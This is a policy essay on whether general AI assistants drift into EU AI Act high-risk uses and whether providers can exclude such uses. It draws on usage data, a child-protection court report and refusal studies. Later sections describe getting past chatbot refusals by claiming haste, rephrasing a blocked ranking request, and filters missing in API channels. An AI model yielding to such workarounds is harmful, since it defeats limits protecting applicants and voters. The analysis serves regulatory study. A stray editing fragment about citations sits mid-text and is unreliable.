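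A regulator could instead classify an agent by the most it may ever do. Feng and colleagues' certificates already include a maximum level of autonomy, and a similar limit on permissions would let an agent's access vary within that limit. This works for an agent that can only ever open the calendar and the leave records, but it works badly for one that operates a whole computer, because that agent's maximum is close to everything its user can do.

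Nannini and colleagues suggest a finer method, in which software classifies each action as the agent proposes it. An action such as "record a low rating for this waiter" would inherit the risks of the decision, business process and field to which it belongs. The software would combine these with live information, such as the model's confidence, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. Hourly changes then matter much less. But the software must recognise, for example, that a table comparing six waiters is an appraisal, so it still has to determine the purpose of each action.

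Users also grant permissions themselves. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have. This protects pay records from a junior employee's agent, but the restaurant owner can see everything, so the rule places no limit on the cost-cutting agent. Defenders of the approach can reply that granting access leaves a record, and that the software could warn the owner at that moment about the duties that might follow.

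A think tank called interface proposes shifting responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It compares this with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The comparison is less helpful if the user increases the agent's autonomy, for example by switching off approval requests.

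Even an approval setting that stays on may provide little oversight. A manager who accepts 200 requests a day, each within two seconds, is in practice an observer rather than an approver. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, which would identify such a manager. However, these figures come from use, so an inspector could not find them in the agent's configuration.

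### Influence without permissions

Suppose a child protection worker pastes case notes into a text-only assistant and files its draft as a court report. The assistant has no tools and cannot reach the court's systems, but if the draft understates the danger to a child, the judge may rely on that mistake.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can reply that an agent with no tools may still have efficacy. They give ChatGPT-3.5 without tools an efficacy score of 2 because it can influence people's thinking and decisions. But it would get the same score if it were used to draft a menu. They describe the scale as initial guidance and call for further analysis of the sector in which an agent works, which means looking at its use.

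An inventory would do better, because it would list the child among the affected persons. But the assistant's provider cannot list a child it doesn't know about, and the worker's employer can do so only if it knows about the report. Professional rules already govern the worker's own right to file documents with the court, which a defender might say is the permission that matters. Those rules make the worker answerable for the report but impose no duty on the assistant's provider. An AI law would still have to refer to what the worker used the assistant for in order to treat the court report differently from the menu.

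## Evidence on how far use drifts, and into what

The choice between these approaches depends partly on how often people use general assistants for work like that court report. If employers, schools and courts seldom use them for anything listed in Annex III, it may be enough to put the high-risk duties on the few who do, as Article 25 does. Authorities could find those users, advise them and fine the worst offenders. But if many thousands use them this way, mostly without realising that the law now treats them as providers, few will comply and no authority could pursue them all. The case for rules aimed at the product would then be much stronger.

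Even rare uses of a general-purpose assistant can affect many people. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users. If one in a thousand of them used it once a year to rank ten job applicants, it would rank more than ten million applicants a year, even though hiring would be a tiny part of its traffic.

Usage figures can show three different things, which are easy to confuse:

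- An assistant has many uses from the start. The restaurant owner's could write menus, translate letters and plan parties on the day it went on sale, so nothing has drifted.
- The mix of uses changes. The owner writes fewer menus and asks for more advice. This is use drift, but it need not affect the risk tier.
- Someone begins a use on the high-risk list. The owner starts ranking applicants for a waiter's job.

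There is plenty of data on breadth and on the changing mix, and very little on movement into high-risk uses.

### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied use of ChatGPT's consumer plans from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The team came mostly from OpenAI and analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model labelled individual messages, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the conversations. The labels recorded whether each message was probably part of someone's job, what it was about, and whether the user wanted information or a finished piece of work.

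In June 2024, 53% of messages had nothing to do with work. A year later the figure was 73%. People had not stopped using ChatGPT for their jobs, because work messages multiplied by 3.4 over that year while other messages multiplied by 8. For every 100 messages at the start, the sums are:

47 × 3.4 ≈ 160 work messages

53 × 8 = 424 other messages

Non-work messages now make up 424 of 584, or 73%. Work's share fell from 47% to 27%, but the number of work messages more than tripled. Most Annex III uses happen at work, so the falling work share is not evidence that these uses are becoming rarer.

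More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of people who signed up at the same time. This is use drift, since the same customers changed what they did with the product.

OpenAI now publishes a regularly updated series, described in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it understates business use. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 data files for the marketing news site PPC Land. The main changes were:

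| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

text's citations if needed, and none is used.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In this series, non-work requests reach 67.8% in September 2026, compared with 73% in the 2025 study. The lower figure doesn't mean work use has recovered, because OpenAI enlarged its sample to a million messages a month and restated the earlier months, so the two series are not comparable (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). The fall in programming is also partly due to what OpenAI counts. The series excludes coding agents, and technical work is probably moving to them, according to OpenAI's *How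 ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

The published topic shares group tutoring and health together under practical guidance. In the 2025 study, tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages. For health, EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* gives an OpenAI figure of more than 5% of messages. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives a higher figure, one in ten conversations, based on a panel of American volunteers who shared their chats between July 2025 and June 2026. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a share of conversations is not comparable with a share of messages.

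Large as they are, these uses mostly fall outside Annex III. A student who asks how derivatives work is not having an exam graded, and someone who asks about their own rash is not a public authority deciding who gets healthcare. (Medical device law is a separate route into the high-risk tier.)

In Chatterji and colleagues' study, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. California's companion chatbot law might apply to an assistant that people use for companionship, but Annex III does not list companionship as a high-risk use.

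A use that accounts for a small share of messages can still involve many people. EMARKETER reports from the same OpenAI data that about a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users ask it about healthcare each week, although only about 5% of messages are about healthcare. Hiring could be even harder to detect from message shares, because a restaurant may look for a waiter only twice a year.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. This is limited evidence of drift because the count is cumulative and can only rise. Someone who tried translation once in March still has it in their total in August. A better sign is that the same users were sending 50% more messages a day, although that shows heavier use rather than new uses.

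### Decisions and borrowed tasks at work

Some figures on work use sound closer to the high-risk list. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decision-making is the largest category of American work use, at 21.6% of requests, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These requests could include managers asking whom to promote, but the percentages alone don't show whether they do.

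The labels, however, come from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which puts making decisions and solving problems in one group. Judging by the codes in OpenAI's guide to an earlier version of the data, that group includes making legal decisions and authorising transactions, but also diagnosing faulty equipment and editing documents. A good part of the 21.6% could be people editing their writing.

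Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, looked at how often people use ChatGPT for tasks that belong to somebody else's occupation. They took more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight occupational groups and matched each message to an activity in O*NET. Of these messages, 61.5% were generic, such as writing emails. Another 21.8% concerned the sender's own occupation and 16.8% concerned a different one. Without the generic messages, the share of borrowed tasks is:

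16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8) ≈ 43.5%

Among people who sent a typical number of messages, borrowing was slightly more common in the smallest workplaces. It made up 18.9% of work messages at companies with two to five ChatGPT seats, and 16.3% at companies with more than a hundred. Chin and Richmond suggest that workers in small firms may have no specialist to ask, which fits the restaurant owner who does the hiring because there is no HR department.

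But most borrowed tasks are harmless. Chin and Richmond's common examples include drafting advertisements, calculating financial data and fixing software. Human resources staff borrowed more than most, at 69% of their occupation-specific messages, so less than a third of those messages concerned human resources work. The share that involved comparing candidates, rather than tasks like writing a holiday policy, is unknown. None of the eight groups consists of teachers, police officers or social workers, whose work also falls partly under Annex III.

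Chin and Richmond got people's occupations from their ChatGPT Business profiles, but took the messages from the same people's individual accounts. Staff were therefore doing some of their work in accounts that their employer might not be able to see. That weakens the argument that an employer is well placed to notice when its staff change an assistant's purpose.

Workers also seem to keep using AI for tasks outside their role. According to OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), these tasks become a regular part of how they use it.

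### Coding tools that became office agents

Agents are the clearest case of customers changing what a product is for. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 as a tool for programmers, who run it in a terminal, a window for typing commands. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes Anthropic's surprise at how many people without technical training started using Claude Code. Some had never opened a terminal. They used it to organise folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas.

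Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 and said it emerged because users had repurposed Claude Code for nontechnical work, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* reports. Cowork lets a user give Claude access to a folder on their computer, where it plans and carries out tasks with less step-by-step prompting, such as turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses.

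This supports the critics' claim that users choose a general agent's real purposes after release. But it also undercuts BSA's argument that a provider cannot see customers change a product's purpose, because Anthropic saw this happen and built a business on it. However, a company can more easily notice thousands of people sorting folders than one employer ranking CVs.

None of the uses Anthropic describes from this period is on the high-risk list. But users had moved the agent from source code to office files. An agent that can tidy a folder can also read the files in it, including any job applications.

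Anthropic later sampled 1.2 million Cowork sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May 2026, and an automated system sorted them by use into 20 categories. The largest was business process and operations (33.4%), followed by content creation and copywriting (16.4%). Software development accounted for only 8.7%, but this is not itself evidence of drift, because Anthropic designed Cowork for office work and programmers still had Claude Code.

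Anthropic acknowledges that human resources has no category of its own and says that HR work, like finance and marketing, mostly falls under business process and operations. That category holds about 400,000 of the sampled sessions. If 1% of them involved ranking applicants or appraising staff, the sample would contain about 4,000 such sessions, but the published figures would not show them.

Anthropic's own example shows how fine the distinctions would have to be. A hiring manager might use Cowork to schedule meetings and synthesise interview feedback. The Commission's hiring examples treat scheduling interviews as exempt, but a synthesis of feedback could be a harmless set of notes or a table that ranks the candidates.

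Codex has followed a similar path, though OpenAI also broadened the product. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) says Codex began as a coding tool. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of weekly non-developer users grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations. These multiples are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, which were probably small.

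OpenAI reports that its legal, finance and recruiting departments made Codex, a product built for programmers, their main AI tool around April 2026. Its average recruiter now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, and recruiting is on the Annex III list. But OpenAI measures output in tokens, which measure the amount of text, not the kind of task, so its recruiters may be ranking applicants or may be writing job adverts and cleaning up spreadsheets.

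### Judges and child protection workers

Researchers who survey a single profession can ask about tasks directly. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University asked 502 randomly chosen US federal judges, from bankruptcy courts up to the courts of appeals, about their use of AI, and 112 replied (Northwestern Engineering, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*).

LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 61.6% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, although only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common tools were the AI research service in Westlaw, a legal database (38.4%), and ChatGPT (28.6%).

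The researchers put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way, but this covers only random sampling error. Judges who were interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. If none of the 390 who did not respond had used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 69 out of 502, or about 14%, and the share for ChatGPT would be about 6%. That assumption is extreme, so these figures are lower bounds. Use has probably grown in the year since.

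Of the judges, 30% said they used AI for legal research, 4.5% to "inform decisions", and 1.8%, or about two people, to "make decisions". The decision figures alone could understate high-risk use, because Annex III's entry on courts also covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A European judge who did legal research with ChatGPT could be close to that entry without asking it for a verdict. However, the American judges may have done their research in Westlaw, a specialised product whose maker knows that lawyers and courts use it. The number who used a *general* assistant for this work is therefore between a handful and about 30% of those who replied.

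Several judges were unsure how their staff used AI, and about a quarter had no official policy on it. A court might therefore struggle to tell whether it had become the provider of a high-risk system.

The best-documented single case is from Victoria, Australia, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The court uses such reports to decide whether a child needs protection, and the parents in this case faced charges over sexual offences. The state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing reported the incident to the information commissioner in December 2023. The commissioner's office (OVIC) published its findings in September 2024 in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

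The worker had entered names and details of the risks to the child, but the finished report played those risks down. It presented a doll that was part of the allegations against the father as an example of the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided. A legal officer spotted the errors before a further hearing about a week later, and the errors did not change the outcome for the child.

The department then reviewed a year of cases handled by the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft documents. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The commissioner's office ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to block access to them until November 2026.

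These numbers show that the report was probably not a one-off, but neither measures high-stakes use. Indicators such as odd phrasing can wrongly flag text that a person wrote, and can miss a ChatGPT draft that somebody edited well. A visit to the website may have had nothing to do with work. The commissioner's office found that the department could see almost nothing of how its staff used these tools, even after it had issued guidance.

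It is also uncertain whether Annex III would cover the Victorian report. The entry on courts concerns systems used by judges or on their behalf, whereas a child protection department is a party asking the court for an order. The entry on public services mainly concerns eligibility for benefits and services. Even a perfect count of Annex III uses might therefore leave out this case, although a mistake in the report could have kept a child in danger.

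### Why the published data cannot settle the dispute

No published data series measures how often people use general assistants for the purposes listed in Annex III. Schnurr's example of a company whose HR staff use a general assistant to compare candidates is plausible, but nobody knows how many companies do this.

The usual categories sort requests by form, regardless of what is at stake. The instructions for OpenAI's classifier give "rewrite this HR complaint" as the example of a message that is likely to be part of work. Under the topic labels, this request would probably count as editing user-supplied text, as would shortening a paragraph or correcting an essay. The label would be the same whether the complaint was about a broken printer or was about to get someone fired.

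Rare uses can also vanish from the published figures. OpenAI suppresses any figure that rests on 100 or fewer requests, as Rijo notes. In a monthly sample of a million, 100 requests is 0.01%. Chatterji and colleagues' figures imply that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, since 260 million messages about learning made up 10.2% of the total. At that volume:

0.01% × 2.5 billion = 250,000 messages a day

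A use could therefore occur a quarter of a million times a day and still be too rare to appear.

Signals also omits company accounts, and a large employer that ranks applicants with an AI assistant may well use one. Neither company's data shows what happened after the assistant responded. Chin and Richmond point out that they could not observe whether anybody used ChatGPT's output, how good it was or whether a specialist reviewed it. A ranking that a recruiter glanced at and discarded affects nobody, but it looks the same in the logs as one that decided who got an interview.

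The evidence therefore fits both sides of the dispute. It leaves little doubt that uses change after release, and it shows that some people use general assistants for very sensitive work. It cannot show how common this is among employers, whether one in ten or one in a thousand.

### How someone could count high-risk uses

Much of the technology needed to measure drift already exists. OpenAI's classifiers label messages after the company has removed identifying details, and no researcher reads the text. OpenAI then adds random noise to the totals so that the published numbers reveal almost nothing about any single message. This technique, called differential privacy, would barely change a count in the thousands.

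The labels would have to change. O*NET already has some that resemble uses listed in Annex III, such as "Evaluate personnel capabilities or performance" and "Assess student capabilities, needs, or performance". But the first label might also be applied to a worker's request for help with their own self-assessment, and the second to a parent's question about why their child is behind in maths. A useful label would have to record who is asking, whom the request is about and what decision may follow. A single message to a chat assistant often lacks this information, but an agent's log might contain it. If an agent compares six applicants and then emails five rejections, for example, the log of those actions is evidence of the decision.

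The count should cover the people being assessed as well as the messages. An agent can rank thirty applicants in response to one message, while a user may send forty messages in an hour spent polishing a single appraisal.

Accuracy is a harder problem than it sounds, because even a good classifier struggles to count something rare. Suppose that 1,000 messages in a million really are high-risk uses. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

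0.90 × 1,000 = 900 correct flags

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false flags

Only about 8% of the flags are correct, and the raw count of 10,890 is almost eleven times too high. Analysts can correct for this if they know the two error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the right figures, (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) gives the true share of 0.1%. But if the researchers believed the false-flag rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, the same formula would give about 0.04%, less than half the true share. To estimate that rate accurately, they would need a large set of hand-checked messages, perhaps from volunteers like those on the Rutgers panel.

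To show drift, the count would have to cover the same accounts over time and use the same classifier throughout. Otherwise an influx of recruiters, or a new version of the classifier, could look like a change in behaviour. In Anthropic's Cowork data, the category shares shifted around 11 May in a way that suggested a change in the labelling system, so Anthropic reported only data from after the shift. Running each new classifier on old messages would reveal such breaks, if the company could lawfully keep the messages.

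One company's figures would not be enough to measure drift, because an employer may use ChatGPT for letters, Copilot for CVs and an agent built on Claude for interviews. Several providers would have to apply the same definitions and include business accounts and agents. The French text of 2022 would have given them a reason to do so, because it included a duty to act on widespread misuse. The final Act has no such rule for a general assistant outside the high-risk tier.

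Logs would still not show whether a ranking affected anyone, so researchers would need a survey. They could model it on the one of judges and ask a random sample of employers whether anyone used a general assistant to compare applicants for their most recent vacancy, and whether the comparison affected who got an interview. They would have to question the people who did the hiring, because their managers may not know. They would also have to promise anonymity, because once the high-risk rules apply, a truthful yes could be an admission that the employer had become a provider without completing any of the required paperwork.

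## Evidence on whether providers can keep excluded uses out

A survey of employers could show how many rank applicants with general assistants, but not whether the assistants' providers could have stopped them. BSA maintains that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers need only state excluded uses clearly and consistently in their materials, which would not stop a restaurant owner from uploading thirty CVs for an assistant to rank. How well such exclusions protect applicants depends on whether customers obey them and, if they don't, whether the product hinders the excluded use.

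### Words, product design and training

The maker of Scribe, the imaginary assistant whose documents all exclude hiring, relies only on those documents to prevent that use. It could also build the limit into the product, for example by giving the model standing instructions to decline requests to rank applicants, running a separate filter over questions and answers, or asking business customers about their work before opening their accounts. Or it could change the model itself, by leaving certain material out of the training data or training the model to refuse such requests.

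Terms of service work only if customers follow them or the provider notices when they don't. A filter covers the product it belongs to, but another company using the same model through an API may get the model without the filter. The effects of training carry over to every product that uses the model, but anyone who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) can undo those effects with further training.

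### What device law does with a disclaimer

Medical device law has relied on stated purposes for decades. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer puts on the label and in the instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation. The AI Act's definition uses very similar wording.

Brain Products, a German company, tried to stop its competitor BioSemi from selling equipment that records brain activity and was not certified as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such equipment is not a medical device unless its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if a doctor could find the recordings useful.

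American law also depends on intended use, but regulators can look beyond the label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a manufacturer's "objective intent", which it can infer from the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. But it will not infer a new intended use solely because a company knows that doctors use its authorised device for something else.

Doctors often use medical products for purposes other than the stated one, a practice called off-label use. The FDA regulates what manufacturers market but, as Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* explains, it generally does not regulate how a clinician uses a lawfully marketed product on a particular patient. In the EU, manufacturers' plans for following up a device after sale must include looking for systematic misuse and off-label use, to check whether the stated purpose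 is still correct. Paragraph 12 of the AI Act guidelines does not include such a duty.

Device law has therefore never kept excluded uses out. It tolerates them largely because a trained professional, who owes the patient a duty of care and can lose their licence, decides on each one. A restaurant owner who ignores Scribe's manual has no comparable training or professional duty to the applicants.

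### Chatbots that give medical advice

General chatbots strain this arrangement more, because patients use them without a doctor. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's uploaded health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes its disclaimer that it is "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports a similar disclaimer in the terms for Anthropic's Claude health features.

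In *AI in Medicine*, an article for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Martin and Peile (2026) argue that such a disclaimer cannot keep a product outside the FDA's jurisdiction. They contend that the real intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. Their argument has some force under the objective-intent test, because OpenAI designed the product specifically to read medical records. But OpenAI can respond that explaining a test result is different from diagnosing a disease.

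The FDA has recently become more lenient. Aguilar (2026) reported in *OpenAI invites you to upload medical records to ChatGPT* that, under guidance updated in January, software that gives a single output, even a diagnostic recommendation, is not necessarily a regulated device. For wellness products, Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) says that the analysis now depends on intended use, claims and risk, and that no bodily measurement disqualifies a product by itself.

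In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and took comments until 19 October. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the FDA identified uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use as one risk. The paper also suggests assessing devices by how independently they act and how much an error would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that idea in principle in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

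The paper also raises the idea of assessing AI somewhat as medical schools assess trainees, with examinations, supervised practice and regular re-evaluation. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the test would apply to the final product as configured for users. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers, not doctors, to answer for how these devices perform, but none of these proposals is binding yet.

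According to *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, software counts as a medical device in the EU if it makes a specific medical claim and gives advice relevant to diagnosis or treatment. Chatbots that claim to advise patients are already on the EU market, and the paper calls them "likely illegal". A general assistant that makes no medical claim is in a position more like BioSemi's. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) presents the opposing view, that a language model which provides therapy-like functions should be regulated as a device. Classification would then depend on what the product does rather than on what its maker intends.

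### Telling a model to stay within the rules

The easiest technical way for a company to try to keep its chatbot outside US medical device regulation is to explain to the model what that regulation covers. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this method on 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*.

Each conversation began with a prompt telling the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. The model was allowed to support a professional's judgement but not to replace or direct it. A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

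The researchers then made three requests. They asked for preventive care advice, described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and finally pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model. They then repeated everything with a longer prompt that added 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance. These are the shares of answers that crossed the line:

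| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models followed the instructions on routine questions but mostly broke them in emergencies, where the rule was strictest. Adding the 48 examples did not change the overall rate of forbidden answers in emergencies, and the models gave such answers even without the intern's plea. In a few preventive care conversations, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology. This looks like the work of a separate filter, which suggests that filters can block some of the output that instructions fail to prevent.

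Each percentage is based on only 25 answers, so Llama-3's 52% is 13 answers, and a repeat could easily give 40% or 65%. Both models are several generations old. Weissman and colleagues used the FDA's 2022 guidance, so some of these answers might not count as device-like under the 2026 version.

It is also debatable whether every forbidden answer was a failure. Much of the advice was ordinary first aid, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, and withholding it to protect the model's regulatory status would be worse for the patient. But some of the advice, such as inserting an intravenous catheter, was suitable only for clinicians. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their table shows that Llama-3 recommended aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat.

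The study concludes that regulators need either better ways to confine a model to an approved use or a form of authorisation not tied to specific uses. Its results support that conclusion for prompts, the only method it tested, but are weaker evidence about filters and training.

### Usage policies that permit high-risk work

The large providers' policies have mostly restricted high-risk uses rather than prohibited them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions "without human review" in areas including employment, credit, education, law and medicine, and prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google's policy of December 2024 allowed automated decisions in similar areas under human supervision. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review outputs in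 areas such as law, healthcare and employment, but only where those outputs reached consumers.

Policies like OpenAI's set conditions on how customers do high-risk work. If an employer had ChatGPT rank job applicants and a manager then reviewed the ranking, the employer could have complied with OpenAI's policy while carrying out a use listed in Annex III. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not affect a system's intended purpose, so such policies would not take a broadly marketed assistant out of the high-risk tier.

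This affects how to read BSA's claim, because if a provider allows its assistant to rank job candidates, the rankings do not show that the provider could not have prevented them. In March 2024, for example, Bloomberg reporters had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rank invented, equally qualified CVs 1,000 times and found that it favoured names associated with some racial groups over others. The reporters were testing for bias and did not examine how well a ban on ranking would work.

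### Refusals that leak

Voting advice is a better test because chatbots do try to avoid it. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the American broadcaster NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes the experiment, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the results.

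All five chatbots declined at first. NPR then got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI each gave the liberal and conservative users a list of candidates matching their views. No chatbot gave the independent user a list, and Gemini gave no lists at all. Researchers who study these chatbots call such answers "leaky refusals".

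OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular answer does not represent ordinary use. The objection is fair if the results are used to estimate how often voters get such lists, especially since NPR tried only a few prompts. It matters less for whether an exclusion can hold, because ordinary users also have reason to persist. A busy restaurant owner with thirty CVs to review has every reason to ask again after a refusal, and doing so does not require a sophisticated attack.

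A separate study of voting information shows that limits can also vary by product. Researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had partly used its API. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit answered that it had checked API responses against web responses and found them comparable, so missing safeguards may not explain the errors. But Anthropic's reply confirms that some safeguards are part of its consumer product and may be absent when another company builds on the model. Anthropic also said it had recently improved how Claude handles requests for voting advice by changing the default instructions on Claude.ai, its consumer app.

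If Scribe's maker blocked applicant ranking in the same way, a recruitment firm using the API might never encounter the block. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* had earlier found differences, sometimes large, between the answers of branded chatbots and those of the same models accessed through APIs. It traced these differences to extra safeguards in the chatbots.

Filters can also be missing where a company most wants them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters were off in these chats for eleven months. The chats were with contractors, not the public, but the episode shows that even a working filter gives no protection in a channel where the company has not switched it on.

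### Taking an ability out of the model

Training seems to offer a more thorough solution, since a model cannot use knowledge it never acquired. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. To limit misuse, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

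| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts led the model to solve about a tenth fewer tasks than it otherwise would have. The released version still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. A likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot had trained the model to be very good at programming.

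Moonshot did achieve its stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Removing training data can therefore reduce an ability, but in this case it fell far short of excluding a use.

Removing the underlying capability would work even less well for hiring, because developers could not sell a general-purpose agent that was unable to compare documents.

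Moonshot released Kimi as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. A company that runs a copy on its own computers does not need a Moonshot account or have to use Moonshot's filters. The only technical limit left is the model's training, which the company can change by retraining the model.

### The cost of a block that works

A broad enough block would stop most excluded uses, along with many harmless ones. In early 2024 Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that Gemini consistently sent people asking for voting information to Google Search. The restriction therefore blocked harmless questions about where to vote as well as questions about whom to vote for.

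Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. At those rates, blocking the whole subject to stop requests for voting advice would also block about 50 other conversations for each such request.

Narrower refusals can be arbitrary. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king or China's leader (reported in Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). The Board also found that refusals took many forms, some without explanation, which could confuse users.

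Blocking medical questions would be even more disruptive, since about a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users ask about healthcare. Blocking CV comparisons would affect fewer people, but they would include job applicants and careers advisers.

### Which exclusions are feasible

An exclusion is most likely to work when the request itself reveals the forbidden use and few harmless requests resemble it, as with a request for bomb-making instructions, which is Dantas's example. Even then, the provider has to keep the filter running in every channel.

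Providers can also exclude organised high-risk use fairly well if they control access to the model. Scribe's maker could refuse to connect it to recruitment databases, reject batches of CVs and close the API account of a firm that sells a ranking tool. If Scribe were an agent, its maker could also block it from scoring applicants and then emailing rejections. A determined customer could disguise some of this activity, but a business that depends on Scribe every day would struggle to keep it hidden.

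Occasional use is harder to stop. A filter could block "rank these thirty applicants for a waiter's job", and the owner would at least learn from the refusal that the use is off limits. But the owner could then ask for a table of each person's experience and availability, sorted by years of service, which would still rank the applicants. A filter strict enough to block that request would also block much ordinary office work.

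No provider of a useful general assistant seems able to enforce some exclusions. The provider cannot reliably tell who is comparing two CVs, or know that a manager will use a summary of interview feedback to reject a candidate. It also cannot enforce any exclusion on a model that customers have downloaded.

An employer can sometimes block uses that the provider cannot. OVIC ordered the Victorian department to block ChatGPT for its child protection staff, and the department could do so without interpreting any requests. The block also stopped harmless uses, but only for staff whose mistakes could endanger a child.
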